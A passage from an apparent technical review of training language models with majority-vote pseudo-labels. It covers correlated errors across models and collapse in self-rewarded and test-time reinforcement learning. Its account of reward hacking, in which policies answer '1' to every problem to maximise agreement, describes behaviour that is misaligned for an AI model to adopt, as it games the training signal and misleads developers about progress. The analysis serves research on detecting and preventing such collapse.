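A training run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 shows the effect of bias. Before training, only 0.8% of the solutions from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were correct. During training, its voted labels stayed close to 0% correct, while the share of rollouts that agreed with the winning answer climbed towards 100% and accuracy eventually fell to zero. Each update made the winning answer more probable, so the next vote was more decisive and usually still wrong. By the end, the model's answers hardly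 varied, so a larger sample would have returned the same labels.

### Why agreement does not reveal a wrong majority

A developer without an answer key can see how strongly the solutions agree, but can't tell whether $p$ is above or below one half. In the two-answer example, any given winning margin, such as 20 to 13, is equally likely at $p=0.6$ and $p=0.4$.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right if it leads by $d$ votes:

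$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}.$$

When 14 votes split 8 to 6, the probability that the majority answer is right is 84.5% if $p$ is 0.7 and 15.5% if $p$ is 0.3. A unanimous vote is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second. A larger margin is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to think that the model is usually right on this problem.

Agreement can still help predict which problems in a set a model gets right, if the model tends to agree with itself more on those problems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 solutions, with 50 samples per question in a run. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in all twelve comparisons, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. But on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers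 were wrong.

The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. In a smaller rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did (89% against 82%), but each model's majority answers were right 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than its content, so agreement may be a better guide to correctness on questions without options.

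With weaker models, high agreement can stop predicting correctness. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the small Llama model's majority answer was right on 28.6% of the science problems with at least 75% agreement, and on 30.4% of those with less than 50%. This model was barely better than guessing among four options. For the small Qwen model, the figures were 52.5% and 33.9%.

Larger models do not necessarily make fewer of these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in 15 further samples. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made such errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between samples. A detector that looks for disagreement was no better than chance at finding the repeated errors.

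Rewording the question often fails to expose these errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested this on finance questions and found that 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.80 across rewordings. More than three quarters of those answers were identical in every version. Discarding problems with weak agreement would not remove such errors either.

### Reweighting uncertain votes

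Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage from variation but do not try to correct the bias, because their method has no outside source of correct answers. The method, PC-Dr.DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation.

1. The policy writes 32 solutions to a problem, and a program selects one answer as the label. In the full method, each solution's vote depends on how much more probable the previous update made that solution.
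2. The program forms eight pairs, each with a preferred solution that matches the label and a rejected one that does not.
3. The program computes $\kappa$, the share of solutions that give the most common answer, and sets a temperature $\beta=2\kappa$.
4. Each pair receives a weight proportional to $\nu^{1/\beta}$. Here $\nu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the policy has already moved towards the preferred solution during the current step.

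Low agreement gives a low temperature, which shifts weight towards pairs that already fit the policy's recent movement. These pairs have smaller gradients, so the update tends to be smaller. If $\nu$ is 0.8 for one pair and 0.4 for another, their weights are 59% and 41% under full agreement, but 80% and 20% when $\kappa$ is 0.25.

In practice the differences are probably much smaller. The policy that generated the solutions is also the reference for $\nu$, so every pair has $\nu=0.5$ and equal weight at the start of a step. With the published settings, $\nu$ reaches only 0.525 for a pair whose relative probability has since risen by a factor of 2.7.

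The reweighting doesn't change the label. When the vote is close, it weakens the update whether the label is right or wrong. When a wrong answer has nearly all the votes, the temperature is high and the reweighting gives almost no protection against it. A separate safeguard stores a problem's solutions the first time they are unanimous and trains the model on them again if a later vote contradicts them. This can preserve a wrong answer as well as a correct one.

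In tests of the components on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the full method reached 45.8% on AMC and 73.3% on MATH problems. With the temperature fixed at 2, it reached 42.0% and 72.3%. The adaptive temperature cannot exceed 2, so some of the gain may come from using a lower temperature rather than from adapting it. A comparison with a lower fixed temperature would show whether it does.

Across five models and six benchmarks, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 settings. It scored higher in 18 and tied in four. One of those ties, on GPQA-Diamond, was at 28.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 29.6%. In the other two of the 24, all four methods collapsed. Both were AIME 2025 runs with models that had solved less than 1% of the problems on average before training, so nearly all of their majority answers were probably wrong from the start.

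## Votes across different models: how often they share a wrong answer

More samples from one model can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Another model may not make the same mistake, so some developers poll several models. Suppose three models each answer 80% of problems correctly. If they make mistakes independently, at least two of them are right on 89.6% of problems. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same problems, the vote is right on only 80%, the same as one model alone.

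### Shared errors on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong choices were random | Average agreement |
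|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The random level of agreement on HELM is one third because each question has three wrong options. Most of Hugging Face's questions have nine wrong options. Agreement was above the random level for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

Models can easily share wrong answers more often than the random level, which is calculated as if all wrong options were equally likely. If one option matches a common misconception, even unrelated models will often choose it. A shared error harms a vote whatever its cause, but replacing one model with another won't help much if the question misleads most models.

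Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face; HELM lacked consistent architecture data. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree on errors more often than two average models do, by 13.5 points on HELM and 5.0 on Hugging Face.

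The models a developer would most want in a vote are therefore the most likely to share errors. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially close to the correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

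Shared errors also distort results when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. In the researchers' tests, models weaker than the one supplying the key looked more accurate than they were, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The 63% label accuracy reported for *R-Zero* was also measured against a stronger model's answers, so it may be too high as well.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

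In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) directly tested a vote across models. Their benchmark includes 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, and 15 models answered each question once.

| Method | Questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | about 227 | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 257 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
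| At least one model right | 300 | 98.4% |

Whether majority voting helps depends on the alternative. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not, but the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, and GLM 5.2 beat the vote by just four questions. A developer who doesn't know which model is best could reasonably prefer the vote, though even a modest set of questions with trusted answers might identify a better single model.

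When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose five of the 15 models are right and ten are wrong. If the wrong votes split 4, 3 and 3, the correct option wins with five votes. If nine of the ten choose the same wrong option, that option wins by nine votes to five. In both cases, the question counts towards the 98.4% that at least one model answered correctly.

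The vote got 48 questions wrong. On 27 of them, at most three models were right, so the correct option could not win, because 12 or more wrong votes spread over three options put at least four on one of them. On the other 21, between four and seven models were right. The best single model can beat the vote because a weak model's wrong vote counts as much as a strong model's correct one.

Fifteen independent voters who are each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. The actual vote was right on only 84.3% because the models tended to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong options.

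The 98.4% is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. Finding the correct answer among the 15 would also require a way to recognise it.

The 87% is hard to compare with the 60% on HELM because the paper does not fully define the measure. It may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. In that case, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models choosing wrong options at random would average 67%.

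Some shared failures came from the questions themselves. A few of the hardest questions depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data or on a document missing from the prompt, which adding more models to the vote would not supply. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions whose correct option was "both" or "none of the above".

### Repeated answers to graduate-level science questions

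The leaderboard and law studies used one answer per model and question, so they don't show how much a model's answers to the same question vary. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) drew five answers per question from each of 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. For each question and pair of models, they compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other, up to 25 comparisons in total.

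Let $N_q$ be the number of comparisons between readable answers to question $q$. Let $S_q$ be the number in which both models give the same wrong answer, and $R_q$ the number in which both are right. The rate of shared wrong answers is

$$r=\frac{\sum_q S_q}{\sum_q (N_q-R_q)}.$$

The denominator counts the comparisons in which at least one model is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is A, one model answers A twice and B three times, and the other answers B four times and C once. The second model is always wrong, so all 25 comparisons count. Both models answer B in 3 × 4 = 12 of them, so the rate is 0.48. Kim and colleagues' measure would use only the 15 comparisons in which both models are wrong, which gives 0.80.

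For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, chosen to span the range, the rate ran from 0.021 to 0.465. To separate a pair's own similarity from the pull of tempting options, Tieman and Markou estimated how often the pair would agree by chance. The estimate combines the two models' error rates with how often the other 36 models share wrong answers on the same questions. A corrected score $\kappa$ then gives the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

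$$\kappa=\frac{r-e}{1-e}.$$

If a pair's rate $r$ is 0.30 and its expected rate $e$ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125.

They also looked for a way to predict which models would share errors. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar each pair's texts were by compressing them together, after adjusting for how often each character occurs. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the corrected score was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, so even these pairs shared more errors than the chance estimate.

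This method could help a developer without an answer key choose models for a vote, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether votes among dissimilar models are more accurate. The association was also modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

Ding asked more directly whether agreement between models signals a correct answer. As an exploratory check, Ding compared the majority answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with those of three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions. The expected rates below take into account how often each model chose each wrong letter.

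| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The comparison with Opus, the strongest of the three tiers, has only 12 questions that both models missed, and its result is not statistically significant. The other two comparisons are significant, but they use the same GPT-4.1 answers and largely the same questions, so they are not independent confirmations.

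GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the questions (48% to 63%). According to the key, 6 to 10 of these shared answers were wrong, or at least a fifth. The key may contain mistakes. On one of the six questions that all four models missed, every model answered D and the key listed B.

### Preferences for answer letters

In multiple-choice tests, models may agree because they favour the same letter. Suppose D is correct and two models that don't know the answer each choose A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. They will agree 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose evenly among the three wrong answers, though neither has a misconception about the subject.

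Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time to separate the effect of the letters from that of the content. Ali then looked for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct option rather than the question.

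Most of this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies to the original order. Its accuracy was below 25% when the correct option was not A. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model was right in all four orders, which left a marginal excess of shared failures. That excess was linked to two pairs of near-duplicate models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Including both models from such a pair in a vote is close to counting one model twice.

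Larger models can also favour some answer letters over others. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions.

Letter preferences probably raise the agreement rates on the leaderboards, but nobody has measured by how much. Ali's test for shared failures used only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option a model chose, so it can't show how much of the 60% on HELM comes from letter preferences. Ding's comparison between GPT-4.1 and Claude allows for each model's letter preferences and still finds excess agreement. Developers who use multiple-choice questions can reduce the problem by giving each model the options in a different order.

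### What is known about free-form mathematics

Most problems in OpenMathReasoning ask for a number or an expression, so models can't favour a particular letter or pick from a list of wrong options. They can still reach the same wrong answer by making the same mistake. For example, two models that both forget the appetizer in the restaurant problem will both get $96. Wrong answers can therefore match more often than random guesses would. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, two random wrong guesses would match about once in a thousand times.

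The less often two models give the same wrong answer, the more likely an answer they agree on is to be correct. The table gives the share of agreed answers that would be correct in a hypothetical case where the models are equally accurate and their successes are independent.

| How often the models agree when both are wrong | Each model right 60% of the time | Each model right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
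| 60%, the HELM average | 79% | 9% |
| 33%, random choice among three wrong options | 87% | 16% |
| 5%, widely scattered errors | 98% | 56% |

Agreement between two models is much better evidence that an answer is correct if their wrong answers rarely coincide. On hard problems, even a small rate of shared errors matters, because both models are wrong so often. In practice, models tend to solve the same easier problems, so their successes are not independent.

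There is little direct evidence on mathematics. Kim and colleagues leave complex reasoning and open-ended answers to future research. Ding reports that in confident errors on AIME problems, often no single wrong number recurred, and that many of the answers were unreadable. This suggests fewer shared errors than on GPQA-Diamond, but the evidence comes from repeated runs of OpenAI models, not from a comparison between developers.

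Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors on both AIME and GSM8K, so the choice of models may matter in mathematics as well. However, their overall averages also include eight other benchmarks and don't show how often two models give the same wrong number.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models that supplied the votes in OpenMathReasoning, each had a wrong majority answer on four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. These counts don't show whether the models missed the same four problems, or whether they gave the same wrong answers.

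### Agreement as a reason to check the answer key

Agreement between models can help find errors even when it isn't reliable enough to supply a label. In an analysis that Ali chose after seeing the data, comparing Qwen2.5-7B with two larger models identified its errors better than using 100 of its own samples did.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agreement among models to help find faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Several strong models each attempted a question eight times, and a language model compared their final answers with the reference answer. If the models consistently failed to match it, experts could re-examine the question for a wrong answer or a missing assumption. The experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was correct.

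Of the 2,500 questions, the experts accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and the other models gained about 30 to 40 points. Many of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore faults in the benchmark. Some of the repairs came from models, however, so part of the gain could reflect their influence on the revised answers.

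The same faults affect NVIDIA's measurements of majority voting on this benchmark. Zhai and colleagues found that 36.8% of the mathematics questions that failed their first check had wrong reference answers, so some votes counted as errors may have been right.

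## Majority agreement as a reward: early gains and later collapse

When reinforcement learning rewards a policy for matching the majority answer among its own rollouts, each update makes that answer more likely to win the next vote. Shafayat and colleagues built such a loop, called self-rewarded training (SRT), and ran it until it broke down.

### One step of self-rewarded training

1. The program draws 16 problems from an unlabelled set.
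2. The policy writes 32 solutions to each problem.
3. A majority vote among the 32 final answers gives each problem its label, $y_{\text{majority}}$.
4. Each solution $y$ receives the reward

$$r(y)=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(y)=y_{\text{majority}}\big].$$

5. The program updates the policy once, using all 512 solutions, and starts again with new problems and new votes.

SRT uses the same solutions for the majority vote and for training the policy, so it needs no more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning with 32 rollouts per problem.

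The update uses RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average of the other 31. If $m$ of the 32 solutions match the label, each of them has an advantage of $(32-m)/31$ and each of the others has $-m/31$. With 20 votes for the winning answer, the advantages are +0.39 and −0.65. The researchers also subtract a small penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model.

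### Results with and without an answer key

Most of the experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues trained it on three sets of problems, and repeated each run with gold labels for comparison. They measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems. Each step used 16 problems, so the number of steps in one pass depends on the size of the training set.

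| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | Outcome with voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | Matches the gold-label peak, but collapses if training continues beyond two passes |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | 57 | Matches the gold-label run over ten passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | Peaks after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the gold-label result, then falls |

Accuracy roughly doubled in all three cases before any decline. On DAPO, the doubled accuracy was 75% of the gold-label result, so the gold-label run reached about 2.7 times the starting accuracy. Training on voted labels therefore produced about 60% of the gain from training on gold labels.

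The DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen the whole set once, so repeated practice on the same problems can't explain the decline. DAPO consists mainly of competition problems from the AoPS site and is harder than MATH. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that collapse comes sooner on hard problems because learning to agree on an answer is easier than learning to solve them. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH.

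### Signs of collapse

When accuracy on DAPO fell, the reward suddenly jumped and the KL divergence rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1. For example, it wrote "espionage—" and answered 1 when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is eight.

A policy can maximize the majority-agreement reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If on average 65% of a policy's solutions to a problem agree with the most common answer, its average reward is 0.65. A policy that answers "1" to every problem gets 1.0, the highest possible reward, because its solutions always agree. A perfect solver would get the same reward, but is much harder to reach by training. Once every rollout gives the same answer, all advantages are zero and the rewards no longer change the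 policy.

A developer without an answer key can monitor the reward and the KL divergence, but neither reliably reveals a collapse. The reward also rises when training succeeds, and the KL divergence can stay low, as it did in a similar collapse reported in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The number of distinct final answers in a batch of different problems is a more direct measure. In that paper's runs it fell towards one as the policy collapsed, and counting it requires no labels.

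### The same reward on the test problems

At about the same time as SRT, Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which applies the same reward to the test problems. Ye and colleagues ran TTRL on three models, with 30 passes over each benchmark. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
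|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.2 → 89.2 | 68.8 → 85.8 | 71.0 → 93.7 |
| MATH-500 | 46.9 → 67.1 | 44.4 → 52.5 | 49.2 → 78.4 |
| AMC | 20.8 → 28.6 | 17.5 → 21.1 | 22.4 → 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.1 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 6.7 | 4.4 → 15.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.3 → 2.7 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 1.7 → 6.3 |

The gains are large on the easier benchmarks, where the most common answer is often right. On AIME 2024, the Llama model's average score hardly changed, but it solved fewer different problems. Before training, it solved seven of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards, it solved two every time and never solved the other 28.

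Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no fall in accuracy, although for nearly every problem the policy ended up giving the same answer in every sample. They conjecture that with so few problems, the sampled answers to each one soon match, after which the advantages vanish and training stops changing the policy. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the sampled answers differ, and this favours a shortcut that works on all of them.

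He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, likewise recommend such rewards for small datasets. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They report that training on small datasets avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. But in the AIME 2025 run that Wang and colleagues used to illustrate bias in the vote, training on only 30 problems, almost none of which had a correct majority answer, reduced accuracy to zero.

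### From sharpening to a single answer

He and colleagues derive what a majority reward does to one problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the winning answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting. If training optimised fully against a fixed winner, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong winner gains as quickly as a right one. Real training takes only one gradient step per vote, so it moves the odds in the same direction but by less. He et al. call this effect sharpening.

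They also observed it on individual problems when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems, rewarding confident text instead of agreement with a majority vote. On 22 problems, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

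Sharpening alone does not make the policy answer 1 to every problem. If every problem kept its original majority answer, the policy's accuracy would settle at the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its accuracy with a single solution. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, training on some problems has to change the majority answers to others.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation of how this happens. In their simplified model, each possible answer $k$ to a problem $x$ has a score

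$$\ell_k(x)=\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h}(x)+b_k,$$

where $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the network's internal state just before the answer and $b_k$ is the same for all problems. When $k$ wins a vote, the update raises $b_k$. This makes $k$ slightly more probable on every other problem too, so it wins more votes there, and each win raises $b_k$ again. A real language model has no separate score for each complete answer, but its problems do share parameters, so a similar feedback is plausible.

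The penalty for drifting also steers the change towards the final answer. It adds up over all tokens, so rewriting hundreds of tokens of reasoning is penalised much more than changing the one or two tokens of the answer. Since the reward depends only on the answer, changing those tokens increases agreement with the smallest penalty. In measurements by Ye and colleagues, the answer tokens drifted much faster than the reasoning.

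In the clearest example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on 7,500 MATH problems with majority rewards. Each answer could earn one point for agreeing with the majority and one for being readable. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, almost every answer was 1, which is correct for about 2.4% of the problems. If the errors in the labels had been random and independent, the wrong answers would have varied.

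The reasoning can stay intact while this happens. One problem asked for the sum of the positions of the two vertical asymptotes of

$$y=\frac{5x^2-9}{3x^2+5x+2}.$$

A model trained on majority rewards correctly found the asymptotes at $-2/3$ and $-1$ and added them to get $-5/3$, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

### Leaving the answer out of the update

The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose is to stop training the answer tokens directly. Leaving out some technical terms, the policy normally moves in the direction that increases

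$$\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log\pi(\tau_{i,t}),$$

where $\tau_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage and $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for every token. Outcome masking sets $m_{i,t}$ to 0 for the tokens inside the answer box. If a solution wins the vote, its reasoning becomes more probable, but the update does not directly reinforce the answer that follows. The policy then has to gain agreement mainly by writing reasoning that leads to the same answer. The separation isn't complete, since reasoning and answer tokens depend on the same parameters.

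The full method also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the share of rollouts that give the same answer. Suppose eight rollouts split 4, 3 and 1. A majority vote gives the first group an advantage of +1 and both others −1. With shares as rewards, the advantages are +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, so a close second is hardly penalised. To make the shares more reliable, the policy also reads pairs of its own solutions and writes a short answer after each pair, which counts towards the shares.

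Ye and colleagues trained three models on MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before training | Gold labels | Majority vote | Outcome masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 43.3 |

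These figures make majority voting look safer than it was, because for methods that collapsed, the researchers report the best checkpoint, which they found using trusted answers. Over ten passes through the data, majority voting collapsed while the masked version stayed close to the gold-label run. When the researchers removed only the mask, training collapsed again. Giving answer tokens a quarter of the usual gradient did no harm, but at half the model slowly got worse, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

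Using a stronger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With majority rewards, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from about 76% on MATH validation problems to 79.8%, then ended at 75.1%. With outcome masking, it reached 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

Masking does not correct the labels, so if a wrong answer wins the vote, the update still reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Ye and colleagues argue that training can recover from such votes. They followed 3,795 problems that the model got wrong in all of its first eight solutions, and it solved about 65% of them at least once during training. But this count is cumulative, so repeated attempts would raise it even if the model learned nothing.

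### Simpler safeguards

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse without changing which tokens the policy trains on.

Early stopping is the simplest way to avoid the collapse. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a developer can track accuracy on a small labelled sample and keep the best checkpoint. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to stop close to the peak. Early stopping preserves the gain but does not extend it, and it needs some trusted answers.

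Another approach is to generate all the labels before training. The original model votes once on every problem, and the policy is rewarded for matching the stored majority answers. The answer 1 then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1, so a policy can no longer earn a reward on every problem by always giving the same answer. Training was much more stable than with SRT and accuracy was comparable, which suggests that repeating the vote during training added little. The original model's wrong majority answers remain in the labels throughout training.

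The last way is to train only on easy problems. The researchers kept the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the model's accuracy or by how strongly its solutions agreed. Choosing by agreement needs no answer key. The policy did not collapse during three passes over this subset, which take about as many steps as one pass over the full set. It reached about the same accuracy as the gold-label run on all of DAPO. The reward soon settled near 0.9, meaning most rollouts already agreed, so the policy had little left to learn from the votes. The researchers note that longer training could still end in collapse.

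### What predicts collapse

He et al. tried to prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that the model computes from its own outputs. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Shafayat et al. used smaller batches, so the two studies' step counts are not comparable.

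The choice of reward affected how training failed more than whether it failed. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short solutions, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

He et al. conclude that the timing of collapse depends mainly on how well the model's confidence matches correctness before training. They propose measuring this match by the number of steps until collapse, and use that number to predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning with trusted answers. Obtaining this number requires a trial run, and it describes the model as a whole, so it can't be used to identify the problems on which the majority is wrong.

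Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for differences between models that succeed and models that fail. They trained Qwen and Llama models with majority rewards on 1,024 problems. For each model, they used trusted answers to select problems that it solved at least once but not always in 16 attempts. This selection favoured the vote, because unlabelled data would also include problems that the model cannot solve. Even so, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science problems but collapsed after 500 steps, when its answers converged on a single output.

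More varied outputs did not bring larger gains in a separate experiment with gold labels on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. By that point, the Llama model had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and the Qwen model 29.7. The Llama model's solutions were more varied, but its reasoning often did not support its final answer, even when the answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues call this low faithfulness and conclude that the model had memorised answers instead of learning how to find them. They used a language model to judge faithfulness, and people checked its judgements only on a small scale.

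One experiment tested whether faithfulness matters by preparing Llama-3.2-3B-Base in different ways before reinforcement learning. Some versions were trained on 43,500 solutions with full reasoning, and others on the final solutions to the same problems without the reasoning. Only the versions trained on full reasoning improved substantially with majority rewards. Pretraining on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics increased their improvement, but it did not help under majority rewards without the reasoning examples. Those examples had all been checked for correct final answers, so the successful method still relied on trusted answers before reinforcement learning.

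The finding fits the asymptote example. If a model's answer depends only weakly on its reasoning, training can easily change one without the other. But Ye and colleagues did not measure faithfulness before training, so the connection between the two studies is an inference.

### Would the models have improved anyway?

Most of the large gains from majority rewards come from Qwen models, which can improve for reasons largely unrelated to the labels. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as trusted ones, and methods that succeeded on one model family often failed on others. If a reward unrelated to correctness can raise accuracy, a gain under majority rewards does not show that the model learned anything about correct answers from the votes. Shafayat and colleagues trained only Qwen models and report no run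 with random rewards.

Some of the early gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers. In the published examples, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes reached its token limit before giving a final answer. A model that learns to give a complete answer in the expected form will score higher, even if its mathematics is no better.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the gold labels with the model's most common wrong answer, the kind of error a majority vote makes. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Performance began to drop at 50% for Llama models, and for Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. An improvement in a Qwen model on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that its voted labels were accurate.

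The evidence from Llama is mixed. In the nine-benchmark comparison by Ye and colleagues, majority rewards gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about four fifths of the gain from gold labels, though the whole gain was only 3.5 points. Rahman and colleagues found no useful improvement in the same model. They used fewer problems, drawn from a different source, and Ye and colleagues had used trusted answers to choose their best checkpoint. Neither study included a random-reward control.

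Results from later in training are better evidence of the labels' effect than the early gains are. On DAPO, accuracy kept rising with gold labels after it had begun to fall with majority rewards. Both runs used the same model and problems, so accurate labels made a difference there, whatever caused the early gains.

Contamination is a further concern, because if a model saw the test problems during pretraining, a reward may only make it better at recalling their answers. Ye and colleagues therefore tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2026 and the 2025 and 2026 HMMT competitions, all published after the model. Average accuracy was 4.2% after training with gold labels, 3.3% with outcome masking and 2.2% with majority rewards. Gold labels also did best on these new problems, but the scores are very low and each competition has only about 30 problems. Ye and colleagues give no score for the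 untrained model, so it is unclear from these results whether majority rewards improved its accuracy on new problems.

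## Which label errors change what reinforcement learning teaches

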